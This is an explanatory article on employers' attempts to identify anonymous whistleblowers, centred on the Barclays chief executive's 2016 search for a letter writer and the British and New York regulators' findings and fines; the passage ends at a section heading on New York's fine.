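# Employer attempts to unmask anonymous whistleblowers, and what followed

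## What counts as an attempt to unmask a whistleblower

A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work. Some whistleblowers report anonymously, often because they fear how their employer would react. Some employers then try to identify them by searching computer logs, sending handwriting to an expert, questioning suspects, or getting help from outside the organisation. The best-documented case is at Barclays, the British bank whose chief executive ordered a search for the writer of an anonymous letter in 2016. The *Final Notice* (2018), the decision in which Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined him, describes the case almost day by day.

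Whistleblowing laws mostly deal with what an employer does after it identifies a whistleblower, forbidding dismissal, demotion and similar treatment. Lawmakers have paid much less attention to the employer's attempts to find out who the whistleblower is.

### The terms

An anonymous report is one whose author is unknown to everyone who receives it. A confidential report is one whose author gives the recipient their name on condition that nobody reveals it without consent, according to *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?*, a guide from the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International. Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* points out that people often confuse the two. Someone handling a confidential report can ring the reporter to check a detail, which is usually impossible with an anonymous report. Anonymous reporters do not have to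 trust the recipient to keep their identity secret, but Transparency International's *Anonymous whistleblower reports support civil courage* warns that anonymity is hard to keep when only a few people know the reported facts.

An unmasking attempt is any step an employer, or someone acting for it, takes to learn who made an anonymous report, whether or not the step succeeds. A leak investigation, in which an employer tries to find out who passed internal information to outsiders, is an unmasking attempt if the information was a report of wrongdoing or danger. Retaliation is harm done to someone for reporting.

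Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant discovers that someone has falsified the pressure tests on a tank. If the engineer mails the board an unsigned letter, the report is anonymous. If the engineer calls the compliance officer, gives their name and is promised secrecy, the report is confidential. If the plant manager responds to the unsigned letter by having the IT department list everyone who opened the test files, that is an unmasking attempt, even if the list doesn't help identify the author. If the engineer instead sends the test results to a newspaper and the company asks who supplied them, that is both a leak investigation and an unmasking attempt. It would be only a leak investigation if the newspaper had printed next year's price list. If the manager decides that the engineer is probably the source and moves them to permanent night shifts, that is retaliation.

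Real cases stretch the definition of an unmasking attempt a little, because an employer may look for someone whose name a regulator already has, or for a whistleblower it only assumes exists. HomeStreet, a financial company in Seattle, assumed there was a whistleblower when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked it for accounting documents in 2015, according to the SEC's *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017). These cases still count, because the employer is doing the same thing and the dangers are the same.

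Searching for a whistleblower is harder to distinguish from investigating the allegation. In 2024, a Japanese government panel wanted to ban such searches without hampering investigations, so its report, which Japan's Cabinet Office (2025) published, distinguishes them by purpose. An employer that demands a worker say whether they are the whistleblower is trying to identify the whistleblower, but one that interviews staff, sends out questionnaires and collects documents to establish whether the reported breach took place is not.

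The employer's purpose is probably the right test, but outsiders cannot see it directly, and one interview can serve two purposes. Executives at West Suffolk Hospital in England began their search for the writer of an anonymous letter as a data breach inquiry, because they assumed the writer had taken a patient's address from hospital records. Outram (2021), in *West Suffolk Review*, an independent review for England's health service, accepted that the hospital had to look into a possible breach but found its efforts to identify the writer fundamentally flawed. A practical check is to ask whether the result of each step would help anyone decide if the allegation is true.

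Retaliation has a firmer legal definition. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, which sets minimum standards of whistleblower protection for member states, defines it as a work-related act or omission that is prompted by a report and causes or may cause unjustified detriment to the reporter. Examples include dismissal, withheld promotion, ostracism, industry-wide blacklisting and psychiatric referral, as well as threats and attempts to retaliate. People who report anonymously and are later identified have the same protection as those who gave their names, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true.

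An employer usually has to know or suspect who made a report before it can retaliate. If managers suspect the wrong person, that person can lose their job just as the whistleblower could. European Union law also protects colleagues who are connected to the whistleblower and could suffer retaliation at work, but whether this covers someone suspected by mistake is debatable.

The directive does not separately ban searching for a whistleblower's identity. It requires penalties for hindering a report, retaliating, bringing vexatious proceedings and breaching the confidentiality of a whistleblower's identity. The confidentiality duty covers any information from which someone could deduce who the whistleblower is, which arguably includes the envelope and wording of an unsigned letter. The panel whose report Japan's Cabinet Office published found no ban on such searches in the whistleblower laws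 of any of the major advanced countries. Regulators have therefore used related rules. The SEC charged HomeStreet with impeding communication with the regulator, based on its search and other conduct. The PRA fined the Barclays chief executive for a lack of due skill, care and diligence.

Japan now also bans acts whose purpose is to identify a whistleblower, unless the employer has a justifiable reason. A panel proposed the ban, which took effect on 1 December 2026, the date the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) had given employers in advance.

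### Why a search matters even when it fails

An employer that looks for an author and finds nobody may conclude that it has done no harm. That is usually too generous.

The most direct danger is to the whistleblower. Even a search that doesn't produce a name can shorten the list of candidates, and managers can act on a suspicion. Fear of this is a large part of why people want anonymity. The report from Japan's Cabinet Office cites a survey by the country's Consumer Affairs Agency that asked workers what they would do if they saw a serious breach of the law at work. Among those who would report it, or probably would, and who would go to their employer first, 62.6 percent wanted to do so anonymously. Of that group, 57.4 percent gave as a reason that the employer might mistreat them if they signed. That is a little over a third of all the would-be internal reporters. Because the question was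 hypothetical, the answers are better evidence of what people worry about than of what they would do. The European Union's whistleblower directive also opens by observing that fear of retaliation often discourages people from reporting.

Other staff who hear of a search also have reason to stop trusting the anonymous channel, which works only while people trust it. Barclays never found its letter writer, but the PRA still imposed its fine because it judges senior bankers by the risks they create as well as the damage that follows. The PRA thought that finding the writer would have seriously damaged the bank's whistleblowing culture and might have deterred later whistleblowers.

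Unlike the danger to the author, this harm occurs only if people learn of the search. A search known to only a few people deters nobody until one of them talks, whereas one that requires staff to give fingerprints has an immediate effect. The search at West Suffolk was futile, but Outram called its impact "nothing short of disastrous" for the hospital's staff in general as well as for the suspects. Six of the seven suspects were still distressed and angry fifteen months later. One hospital is not enough evidence to establish how much reporting falls when staff doubt their anonymity.

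A search also draws attention away from the allegation. Outram found no evidence that anyone at the hospital had considered why somebody sent the letter, rather than who sent it. The executives already believed that the writer was malicious. Outram thought it more likely that the writer believed there had been a cover-up because they did not know the hospital had looked into the incidents in the letter. In the HomeStreet case, Jina Choi, who directed the SEC's San Francisco office, said that companies that focus on finding a whistleblower instead of establishing whether anyone broke the law are "severely missing the point".

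A large employer can search for a whistleblower and still investigate the allegations. At Barclays, the compliance department went on checking them while security staff looked for their author. Even there, the PRA concluded that the chief executive's involvement had put the independence of the compliance inquiry at risk.

### The evidence employers use

Employers have looked for authors in several kinds of material:

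- Physical traces have included fingerprints, which West Suffolk Hospital asked suspects to provide, and the record of a postage purchase, which Barclays obtained.
- Handwriting samples went from the hospital to an expert, who compared them with the writing on the envelope.
- Access records gave the hospital a list of staff who had opened the patient's electronic file.
- Messages on work systems are within most employers' reach, and some employers have read staff email for signs of who wrote a report.
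- Questioning of suspects is common, and most of those whom the hospital interviewed found it aggressive.
- Outside help has come from the police, who found fingerprints on the hospital letter's envelope and later released the letter to the hospital, from private investigators, and at Barclays from American "contacts" whom the PRA did not identify.

Much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. An access record, for instance, includes everybody who opened a file for a good reason, and it omits anyone who read the same facts on paper or used a shared terminal. Outram found both gaps at West Suffolk. A search that relies on such evidence tends to produce a group of suspects, most of whom were only doing their jobs.

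### Four questions to ask of each case

1. Who ordered the search, and were they a subject of the report? A person whom the report accuses has a private reason to want the name, and is badly placed to judge whether the report is malicious. The FCA (the Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the Barclays chief executive alongside the PRA) held that his conflict of interest should have kept him at a distance from the letter. The conflict can be less obvious than an accusation by name. At West Suffolk the letter accused a doctor, but it also alleged a cover-up, and one of the executives who led the search had helped to decide how the hospital treated that doctor.

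2. Who could have stopped it? Candidates include compliance officers, lawyers, the board, and the security staff who received the order. It matters whether they knew. If nobody with the standing to object heard of the search, the remedy is a rule about who must hear. If they heard and went along with it, such a rule would have changed nothing.

3. How did it come to light? A director may have asked questions, a suspect may have complained to a regulator, or a journalist may have obtained documents. Penalties deter only to the extent that people expect discovery, so a case that surfaced by luck is discouraging even if the punishment was heavy.

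4. What did it cost those responsible? The cost to the people who ordered the search is a different thing from the cost to the employer, since shareholders or taxpayers bear the latter. Headline figures need care too. HomeStreet paid the SEC $500,000, but that sum also settled charges of improper accounting, and nobody outside the negotiation can say how much of it was for the hunt.

### The cases that nobody hears about

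The known cases are a biased sample, because attempts that stay secret leave no public record. The people who know most about an attempt are usually those who ordered it or carried it out, and they have little reason to speak. Even the whistleblower may never find out, because an employer that quietly works out the name can wait some months and give another reason for the dismissal.

The searches that become public therefore probably include a disproportionate share of those that were clumsy, involved many people, or took place in sectors where a regulator can demand documents. The West Suffolk search became a national story after staff complained to the health service's whistleblowing team about requests for fingerprints. The Barclays search involved far fewer people, and the PRA found that the bank's board learned of it only in early 2017, months after it had ended.

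A sample like this is useful for studying how a search begins and which safeguards failed to stop it, but not for estimating how common searches are or how often they succeed. It probably also makes punishment look more likely than it is, because an official penalty is one of the main ways a case becomes public.

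## How the Barclays chief executive tried to find a letter writer

In June 2016, Jes Staley had been chief executive of Barclays for less than seven months. He had spent decades at JPMorgan Chase, and hiring senior people from competitors was an important part of his plan for Barclays. One new hire, whom the PRA calls Employee A, was a friend and former colleague. Staley had initiated the recruitment but took no part in the interviews.

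A specialist team in Barclays' compliance department, Investigations and Whistleblowing, handled anonymous reports. The team logged each report, decided whether it counted as whistleblowing and arranged an investigation. The bank's policy allowed a search for an anonymous author only if the team had found the allegations both false and malicious. The policy formally protected only employees, but the team handled letters from apparent outsiders the same way, partly because it is hard to tell where an anonymous letter comes from.

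Regulators in Britain and the United States later reconstructed what happened. The PRA's notice gives the fuller chronology. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises the bank's New York branch, set out its findings in a December 2018 consent order, a settlement in which a firm agrees to penalties and undertakings. Summaries of the order by lawyers and journalists describe more of what people inside the bank told each other.

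### The two letters

On 21 June 2016, a member of the Barclays board received the First Letter. The writer used the name "John Q. Public" and claimed to represent a long-term institutional shareholder. The writer raised concerns of a personal nature about Employee A, questioned how Barclays had recruited him, and asked what Staley had known and done about the concerns at a previous employer. The writer said copies had gone to other directors but not to Staley.

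Compliance received the letter the same day and considered it a whistleblower's report. Staley nevertheless had a copy by 23 June, when two senior colleagues asked him to address the board about it. He told the directors that the personal issues were in the past, that he had made sure human resources ran a suitable process, that he had not made the decision to hire, and that he still thought Employee A was a good hire.

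The first control had already failed, because a letter that was partly about the chief executive had reached him within two days. Under the bank's procedures it should have gone to the whistleblowing team, but it circulated among senior management instead, according to BBC News' *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*. Cooley and Robinson (2019), in *New York Issues Whistleblower Guidance to All DFS-Regulated Institutions*, add that nobody immediately recognised it as a whistleblower complaint. They also say the bank's guidance did not deal properly with complaints that involved senior managers and might also be sent to them.

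According to KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case*, the New York department blamed the directors for not making sure that Staley had nothing more to do with the investigation after they discussed the letter with him. It did not blame them for the discussion itself. They could probably have put the allegations to him without letting him keep the letter.

Staley emailed the letter that day to a friend outside the bank who had worked with both him and Employee A, and on 26 June he discussed it with another. He wanted them to support Employee A if the letter became public. His motive was kind, but he was circulating a complaint about himself while colleagues were investigating it. A careful chief executive would have answered the board's questions, returned his copy and left the rest to Compliance. The PRA treated Staley's conversations with these friends as further evidence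 that he had failed to exercise impartial judgement.

The Second Letter reached the bank's New York office on 24 June. It raised similar concerns, but its writers described themselves as Barclays employees. Hamblin (2019), in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*, reports that they signed as "Concerned FIGers", after the Financial Institutions Group that the new executive had joined.

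Staley knew of the Second Letter by 28 June and thought the same people had probably written both. He was already convinced that the First Letter came from somebody at his former employer, so he concluded that the Second did too and that he was facing a campaign. But if the same people had written both letters, they could equally have been Barclays employees, even though the First Letter was signed as from a shareholder.

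### The first search and the advice to stop

On 28 June, Staley asked Group Security, the department that investigated threats to the bank, to get the First Letter from human resources and find out who wrote it. Security asked for the letter but never received it. The department also warned colleagues in the United States that they might have to examine a letter and an envelope, and asked what their contacts could do to trace a sender.

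Staley had not asked Compliance whether anyone should be looking for the writer. A careful chief executive would have asked that first and, because the letter concerned him, left the answer to others. The bank also had no effective check on him at this point, since Security began enquiries at his request alone.

The next day, 29 June, Staley met the head of compliance, the general counsel (the bank's chief lawyer), the human resources director and his own chief of staff. They told him that trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter was generally a bad idea, that Compliance might consider the First Letter a whistleblower's report, and that he should therefore stay out of the matter and not look for the authors. According to the PRA, this was the first time he understood that the First Letter might count as whistleblowing. He was frustrated but accepted the advice.

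The whistleblowing team also told Security that tracing the author was unacceptable, and Security told its American colleagues that it no longer needed their help. According to Hamblin's summary of the New York order, the head of the whistleblowing team told the bank's chief information security officer to make no further efforts without express approval from Compliance.

Up to this point the bank's specialists had done their job quickly, but both Hamblin and Cooley and Robinson report that Compliance made no record of the warning to Staley. A two-line email to him, copied to Security, could have stated that the letters were whistleblowing cases and that only Compliance could authorise a search. Everyone would then have had the same text to refer to. Without it, the instruction depended on people remembering it and choosing to follow it.

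### The misread call with Compliance

Staley soon had other chances to learn how the bank was treating the letters. On 5 July he received a monthly report on significant whistleblowing cases. It listed two linked cases and briefly described an anonymous letter alleging that an employee had behaved contrary to the bank's values in the past. On 7 July he had his office ask the whistleblowing team whether the letters were whistleblowing reports, and the team said they were. Neither Staley nor his office remembers whether anyone passed the answer on to him.

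On 8 July, Compliance told Staley by telephone that the investigation was still open but that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated. It also said it would not look for the author in a case like this. Staley does not recall the details of the conversation. According to the PRA, he understood "unsubstantiated" to mean that the bank no longer regarded the First Letter as a whistleblower's report, and concluded that as chief executive he could now decide what to do about it.

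This was a serious mistake about how whistleblowing works. An allegation is unsubstantiated when investigators have not found enough evidence to support it, which often happens to people who report honestly. If they lost their protection at that point, nobody could safely report a suspicion they could not prove.

A careful chief executive would have told Compliance that he wanted to resume the search, asked whether he could, and got the answer in writing. The PRA criticised Staley for doing none of this. If he had asked, he would have learned that the case was still open and that it was up to Compliance to decide on any search.

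Compliance could also have done more. Its note after the call recorded that it had updated Staley and that there were no follow-up issues or concerns. Yet nine days earlier, the head of compliance had been at the meeting where colleagues had to talk Staley out of trying to find out who had written the letters. Staley's renewed interest in their status was a good reason to ask what he intended to do and to send him the warning in writing.

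### The second search

The call took place on a Friday. The following Monday, 11 July, Staley went back to Security and said he had "received clearance" to look for the writer of the First Letter. He did not tell the rest of the board or the executive committee, or anyone in Compliance, Legal or human resources.

Security took his word for it. Less than two weeks earlier, the whistleblowing team had told Security that tracing the author was unacceptable. The obvious step was to ask the team whether it had changed its mind, but nobody did, perhaps because the request came from the bank's most senior executive and checking it might have looked like calling him a liar. A control has to work in that situation, but this one depended on a subordinate being willing to doubt the chief executive.

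Staley's chief of staff also knew enough to object, having attended the meeting on 29 June and since heard from the head of the whistleblowing team that the letters were formal whistleblowing cases. According to KYC360, the New York department was surprised that the chief of staff, on learning of the new search, neither objected nor checked with the head of compliance or the general counsel that they had cleared it.

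On 12 July, Staley's office sent Security a copy of the envelope, and Security arranged for the original to go to an employee in the United States. According to Cooley and Robinson, the employee was a cybersecurity intelligence analyst whom the bank had temporarily assigned to an outside organisation that included law enforcement agents. The analyst asked for help from an inspector at the US Postal Inspection Service, the postal service's criminal investigation division.

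In Hamblin's account, the inspector heard that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved "potential criminal activity". Nobody told the inspector that the letter was about an executive's hiring, that the bank was in no imminent danger, or that there was no evidence of a crime. Personnel Today reported in May 2018, without giving a source, that postal officials later said they would not have helped if they had known the true nature of the request.

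The inspector's help mattered because an employer cannot normally find out where a stranger bought postage. On 27 July the American contacts supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage purchase for the First Letter, and Staley received the information the same day. He had kept the search from Legal, so probably no lawyer had reviewed whether the bank should approach a public investigator or what the analyst would tell one.

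The next day, Staley attended a board meeting where the directors noted how the whistleblowing policy applied to anonymous correspondence. They also made the audit committee responsible for ensuring that management could handle disclosures from "any person", including anonymous ones. Staley did not use this good opportunity to stop the search or tell the board about it.

On 2 August, Staley texted Security to ask for news. Security replied that it was trying to get video footage of the postage purchase. A day later it told him it could not obtain the footage and had been unable to identify the author. Staley then asked whether there was any way to respond to the writer, and on 5 August Security told him there wasn't. The PRA found no later messages between them about identifying the author.

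*Banks and Whistleblowers* (Berkowitz, 2019) describes the postal employee viewing videos to identify the writer. The PRA's account is consistent with this, since the inspector may have watched footage that the bank never received. Either way, the search ended because there were no more leads, not because a control at the bank stopped it.

The whistleblowing team had in substance finished its own inquiry by 13 September, finding the allegations unsubstantiated and "nothing untoward".

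### How the board found out

Barclays' *Statement re FCA and PRA investigations* (2017) attributes the discovery of the search to an employee who raised a concern about, among other things, the adequacy of the bank's whistleblowing procedures. Berkowitz's summary of the New York order says a third anonymous letter revealed the search in January 2017. Berkowitz is not reliable on every detail, and says Staley told the whistleblowing team to log the first complaints, which does not fit the other accounts. But KYC360 also dates the disclosure to January and describes it as whistleblowing. The third letter therefore probably came from someone who wrote as an employee.

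If so, the board learned of the search for one anonymous writer only because another anonymous writer wrote in. Several people in Staley's office and in Security knew of the search at the time, but none of the accounts describes any of them openly telling a director.

The board hired the law firm Simmons & Simmons to investigate, and the deputy chairman, Sir Gerry Grimstone, led the work. Barclays said it notified the regulators promptly. The PRA dates the notice to early March, after the preliminary findings. Orrick's *NYDFS fines international bank $15 million after whistleblower investigation* (2018) lists, among the violations the New York department found, a failure to report the misconduct to the department immediately on discovering it. The British regulators opened their investigations on 7 April 2017, and the bank announced them three days later.

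### Staley's reasons and the regulators' answers

The board accepted that Staley "honestly, but mistakenly" believed he was allowed to identify the author. The FCA and the PRA fined him for a lack of care but did not find that he had breached the separate duty to act with integrity. They did not accept that his reasons justified the search.

**He wanted to protect a colleague.** Staley thought the First Letter was an attempt to "assassinate" Employee A's character, and that the bank was obliged to protect its employees. He also worried that such attacks would make it harder to hire and keep senior people. IBTimes UK's *Barclays security chief faces internal probe over whistle-blower scandal* quotes his April 2017 message to staff, in which he called the letters "an unfair personal attack". POGO's *Financial Sector Whistleblower Safeguards*, drawing on news reports of that message, reports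 that he had wanted the writer's name so that he could urge them to "stop the harassment".

The PRA did not dispute that an employer should protect its staff from malicious attacks, but it said Staley was the wrong person to do it here. Some of the complaint was about him, he was a key witness, and the hiring strategy he wanted to defend was his own. His plan to ask the writer to stop made matters worse, because even a polite request from a chief executive is pressure to drop a complaint. The PRA held that he should have avoided any step that others could see as an attempt to make the writer withdraw the complaint or not repeat it.

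**Staley believed the letter was malicious and came from outside the bank.** He thought the allegations were false and that the author had worked with him and Employee A at a former employer. But he believed some of the historic allegations about Employee A were correct, and the letter was right that he had instigated Employee A's hiring. The PRA took no position on whether the allegations about Employee A were accurate, but it concluded that nobody could immediately dismiss a complaint with some factual basis.

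Nobody ever identified the letter's author, so Staley may have been right about who wrote it. The PRA's criticism applies either way, because he had no good evidence for his belief when he acted on it, and the Second Letter gave him a reason to doubt it.

Staley's best argument was that the policy covered only employees, and he had read it correctly. The writer of the First Letter claimed to be a shareholder, and British rules did not require banks to protect reports from "any person" until 7 September 2016, a month after the search ended.

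The PRA gave three answers. First, Staley knew after the meeting of 29 June that the bank might be treating the First Letter as whistleblowing, and since he was no expert, he should have asked people who were. Second, he accepted that the policy could cover the Second Letter, and he thought the same people had written both, so finding the author of one letter would probably expose the author of the other. Third, a chief executive should have been especially careful about whistleblowing when the rules were about to change.

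The last answer is the weakest, since it comes close to judging Staley by a rule that did not yet apply. The second is hard to rebut. Staley was inconsistent if he left the Second Letter alone because employees might have written it, yet tried to identify the person he believed had written both letters.

### Where the British and New York accounts differ

Both accounts come from settlements. Staley himself settled with the British regulators, while the bank and its New York branch settled with the New York department, as Barclays (2018) announced. (Hamblin mistakenly writes that the department persuaded a federal court to make the findings.) The accounts may therefore reflect what different parties were prepared to accept, and they differ on three points that affect how bad Staley's conduct looks.

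The accounts disagree about which letter writers Staley tried to identify. According to the PRA, he sought only the writer of the First Letter and deliberately left the Second Letter alone because it appeared to come from employees. *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (Beyoud, 2018) reports that the New York department found he tried to identify who wrote both.

The bank's own investigation suggests how to reconcile them. Barclays reported in 2017 that Staley initially asked Security to find out who wrote both letters, and that in July he asked only about the first. That is probably what happened, because the bank had little reason to make its chief executive look worse than he was. It also weakens his defence. If he asked for both names in June, he was not then respecting the limits of the policy, and the distinction between a shareholder's letter and an employees'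 letter came later.

The two accounts also differ on how firmly colleagues warned Staley. The PRA describes fairly mild advice on 29 June, followed by an update on 8 July that he misunderstood. In the New York version, the head of compliance and the general counsel "firmly" advised him against the search at the first meeting. Days later, the head of the whistleblowing team told him that the letters were a whistleblowing matter, urged him not to try to identify the writers, and explained that the policy's narrow exceptions did not apply. According to Hamblin, the head of the team was left thinking that Staley had agreed.

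This second warning is probably the conversation that the PRA places on 8 July, although KYC360 dates it to 9 July. If the New York version is accurate, it is hard to see how Staley could have taken it for clearance. But the head of the whistleblowing team had an interest in remembering a clear warning and Staley an ambiguous one, and there was no written record to settle the question.

The accounts also differ on what Security did. Hamblin writes that the chief information security officer continued after the general counsel and the head of human resources told him the matter was whistleblowing. The PRA says Security stopped on 29 June, before taking any specific steps to find the author.

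The third difference concerns the postal inspector. The PRA mentions only "contacts" in the United States and does not describe what the analyst told them. Barclays had already disclosed that an American law enforcement agency assisted the search and that Staley later learned of this. Only the New York order, according to summaries of it, covers the talk of a threat and a possible crime. The British notice describes a chief executive who failed to consult his colleagues. The New York findings add that the bank obtained a criminal investigator's help by giving a misleading description of the letter. None of the accounts says that Staley chose that description or knew of it at the time, but once he learned that an agency had helped, he could have asked why it had agreed to.

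The New York department replaced its online statement about three hours after publishing it, according to Bloomberg's *Details of Staley Allegations Are Revealed, Then Deleted, by DFS*. The department first wrote that Staley wanted to shield the new executive from "unwanted and unfair publicity", then changed this to a "personal attack", which is closer to Staley's own explanation. It also removed the words "of his choosing" from a passage about his ability to recruit senior people, and deleted an allegation by the whistleblower about his departure from his previous employer. It declined to explain the changes.

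The New York department also faulted the bank more broadly. It found that Barclays had exempted its directors and most senior managers from the annual whistleblowing training required of other staff, so the people most likely to receive a complaint about a top executive did not have to learn how to handle it. According to KYC360, the department also found that a "senior, influential" member of staff had made it known in parts of the bank that people who complained anonymously did not deserve a hearing.

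## What regulators imposed on Staley and on Barclays

Two British regulators fined Staley in May 2018 but took no enforcement action against Barclays. That December, a New York regulator fined the bank but not Staley. All three regulators required Barclays to report to them on how it treats whistleblowers.

### How the British regulators calculated the fines

The PRA and the FCA each applied its own five-step procedure for fining individuals, and the two procedures are similar. The first step takes away any money the person made from the breach, and Staley had made none. The second step sets a percentage of the person's annual income, depending on how serious the breach was. The PRA normally uses income from the last tax year before the breach ended, but Staley had been in his job for only four months of that year, so it scaled his pay and share awards to the 12 months before the breach.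 This gave £4,589,048.62.

The PRA set the rate at 10 percent and gave four reasons. Staley was very senior. The bank had lost no money, although finding the writer would have greatly harmed its whistleblowing culture. His behaviour was "at the lower end of the scale" for a breach of this rule. He also had no disciplinary record and seemed unlikely to repeat the breach.

At the third step, a regulator can adjust the figure for aggravating and mitigating factors, but neither the PRA nor the FCA did so. The PRA considered Staley's clean record, his cooperation (adequate, but no better than it would normally expect), the approaching change in the whistleblowing rules, and the fine the FCA was planning. The FCA weighed his clean record against the large amount that official bodies had published about whistleblowing and conflicts of interest before June 2016.

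The fourth step allows an increase if the fine would otherwise be too small to deter the person or others. Neither regulator used it, and the PRA thought the existing figure would "send a clear message" to senior managers. The last step cuts the fine by 30 percent for settling early.

| Step | PRA | FCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Profit from the breach | £0 | £0 |
| 2. Seriousness: 10% of £4,589,048.62 | £458,900 | £458,904.86 |
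| 3. Aggravating and mitigating factors | No change | No change |
| 4. Increase for deterrence | None | None |
| 5. After the 30% settlement discount | £321,230 | £321,233.40, rounded to £321,200 |

The two fines differ only because of rounding. Together they came to £642,430, or 14 percent of the annual income the regulators used. Without the discount, they would have come to £917,800, or 20 percent.

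The FCA's scale has five fixed rates: 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. It applied 10 percent to Staley, so the next rate up was 20 percent. At that rate, the FCA's fine alone would have been about £642,500 after the discount, about as much as he paid to both regulators combined.

Barclays' *FCA and PRA publish final notices following investigation into Jes Staley* (2018) confirms that the board also cut Staley's variable pay for 2016 by £500,000 because of the search. The cut and the fines total £1,142,430, about a quarter of the same annual income. White and Jones (2018), in *Barclays CEO fined $1.5 million for trying to unmask whistleblower*, converted the combined sum to $1.5 million and reported that no sitting chief executive of a major British bank had received such a fine before. American Banker later gave about $1.5 million as the British fine alone, which is too high.

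### Why the regulators found a lack of care

The regulators fined Staley under Individual Conduct Rule 2, which requires senior bankers in Britain to act with due skill, care and diligence, rather than under Rule 1, which requires them to act with integrity.

The test for care is objective, so the regulators asked what a reasonable chief executive would have done in Staley's position and did not have to prove that he knew the bank's policy forbade the search. They expected more of a chief executive than of other employees.

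An integrity case would have depended much more on what Staley believed. If he knew he had no clearance when he told Security that he did, he lied to his own staff to get around a control, which would be hard to call carelessness. If he had misunderstood his call with Compliance, he made an honest mistake. The British regulators accepted that he had misunderstood, and the FCA classed the breach as negligent.

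The regulators probably had little choice on the evidence they described, because no full record of the call existed to contradict Staley. Poor record-keeping at Barclays may therefore have protected its chief executive from the more serious charge.

### Why Staley kept his job

The regulators, the board and the shareholders each had some power to end Staley's time as chief executive, and none of them used it.

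The regulators did not find that Staley lacked "fitness and propriety", the standard for holding a senior post at a British bank. An article on the legal blogging site LexBlog notes that such a finding would have removed him. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK Regulators Fine Barclays' CEO for Errors of Judgement* (2018) describes removal as one of the harsher sanctions the regulators decided against. The FCA banned Staley from senior financial roles in 2025, after a tribunal upheld its decision in a separate case. That case concerned misleading statements about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, according to CIR Magazine's *FCA fines and bans former Barclays CEO Staley*.

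Barclays' board decided to back Staley before the regulators had reached their conclusions. When the bank announced the investigations in April 2017, its chairman, John McFarlane, said Staley had the board's unanimous confidence and that it would support his reappointment (Board Agenda, 2017). The board left only the size of his pay cut to be decided after the regulators had finished. It already had its law firm's findings, but its decision would have been awkward to reverse if the regulators had found something worse.

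According to Euromoney's *Barclays*, McFarlane also told shareholders in 2017 that a driver doesn't lose their licence for going through one red light, and that Staley had "just made a mistake" as long as he had not succeeded in identifying the writer. It is hard to defend Staley on the ground that he failed, because he asked for the name and Security could not find it. The PRA, by contrast, counted the damage that a successful search would have done.

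Staley stood for re-election by shareholders on 1 May 2018 with the board's recommendation, and McFarlane later said that shareholders had reiterated their support. Barclays' *FCA and PRA conclude investigations* (2018) had told them on 20 April that the regulators alleged a lack of care and proposed to fine him, but did not allege a lack of integrity. The regulators did not publish the full chronology until 11 May, so shareholders voted without the official account of how Staley had restarted the search.

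### The advice that Staley took for twelve days

The PRA put the breach at the lower end of the scale on the grounds that the misconduct was not prolonged, that it concerned one incident, and that Staley "accepted advice from his colleagues to step aside". The last reason is hard to reconcile with the PRA's own chronology, in which Staley accepted the advice on 29 June and ordered Security to resume on 11 July.

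In the PRA's defence, a chief executive who had immediately ignored his lawyers' advice would have behaved worse, and a penalty scale should leave room to punish that more severely. Staley also believed that the letter's status had changed. If he had been right, the advice arguably no longer applied.

But part of the advice did not depend on the letter's status. Staley's colleagues had warned him against tracing anonymous authors in general, and Compliance had later ruled out a search in a case like this one. Even if he misunderstood the word "unsubstantiated", he had no reason to think that either statement had stopped applying.

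The PRA also relied on this advice to establish the breach, because the advice had put Staley on notice. A regulator can fairly treat one fact as both mitigating and aggravating, but the mitigation here is small. The advice stopped one search before Security had taken any specific step to find the author, but it did not stop the search in which American contacts traced the postage.

The other two reasons are also debatable. The period from the first order to Security's last message was fairly short, at less than six weeks with a 12-day pause, but it ended when Security ran out of leads. Whether there was one incident depends on how one counts. The PRA says Staley pursued one letter, but he gave two separate orders to do so, and Cleary Gottlieb describes "repeated attempts".

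The fine would probably have been the same without the disputed reason. The FCA also arrived at 10 percent, without mentioning in its penalty calculation that Staley took advice. It relied on three other points: he made no profit, consumers and investors faced little or no risk of loss, and he was negligent. It counted his prominence in the industry against him.

The weight that the penalty scale gives to profits and losses is in some ways more worrying than the PRA's weak argument. Most searches for a whistleblower make no money for the person who orders them and cost customers nothing directly. They make people less willing to report, and that harm is hard to quantify. Under such a scale, unmasking will tend to rank as a minor offence, even when a regulator says, as the FCA did, that whistleblowers are vital.

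### Whether the penalty was too light

Much of the published criticism was that Staley kept his job, and some of it appeared before the public knew the size of the fine. Wild (2018), in *For Critics, FCA Fails Test by Giving Barclays CEO Staley a Pass*, quoted Nicholas Querée, a London lawyer, who said the case set an interesting precedent that a person could use their power to unmask a whistleblower "and remain in a regulated post". Moore (2018) asked in *Barclays*, a comment piece published in The Independent the same day, whether anyone would now feel confident in stepping forward.

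After the regulators announced the amount of the fines, Nicky Morgan, who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee, said that a chief executive should set an example to employees and that Staley had clearly failed to do so (Treasury Committee, 2018). She promised to ask the FCA why it thought the fines were appropriate.

Querée himself said a ban was unlikely because Barclays is so important to the financial system that removing its chief executive would have been a momentous step. Wild also reported lawyers' view that a ban or suspension would have required the regulator to prove a lack of integrity, probably against a legal challenge. This was the first case under the Senior Managers Regime, the rules that make named senior bankers personally answerable to regulators. A defeat would have weakened those rules, whereas the settlement produced a fine, a published account of what Staley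 did and his admission of mistakes.

That is a reasonable defence of the decision not to ban him, but it does not explain the amount of the fine. Under the FCA's policy, negligence points to any of the three lowest levels, so the FCA could have treated the breach as negligent and still charged 20 percent. Both regulators could also have increased the fine for deterrence. In their joint announcement they called his conduct "serious errors of judgement", but the PRA placed it near the bottom of the scale when calculating the fine.

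The critics were probably right that staff would notice Staley keeping his job more than the size of his fine. Losing 14 percent of a year's income is unpleasant, but an employee thinking of writing an anonymous letter about a senior colleague could see that the executive who had searched for the last writer still ran the bank. The employee could also see that somebody had reported the search and that regulators had acted on it. Nobody has measured which impression was stronger.

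### Why New York fined the bank

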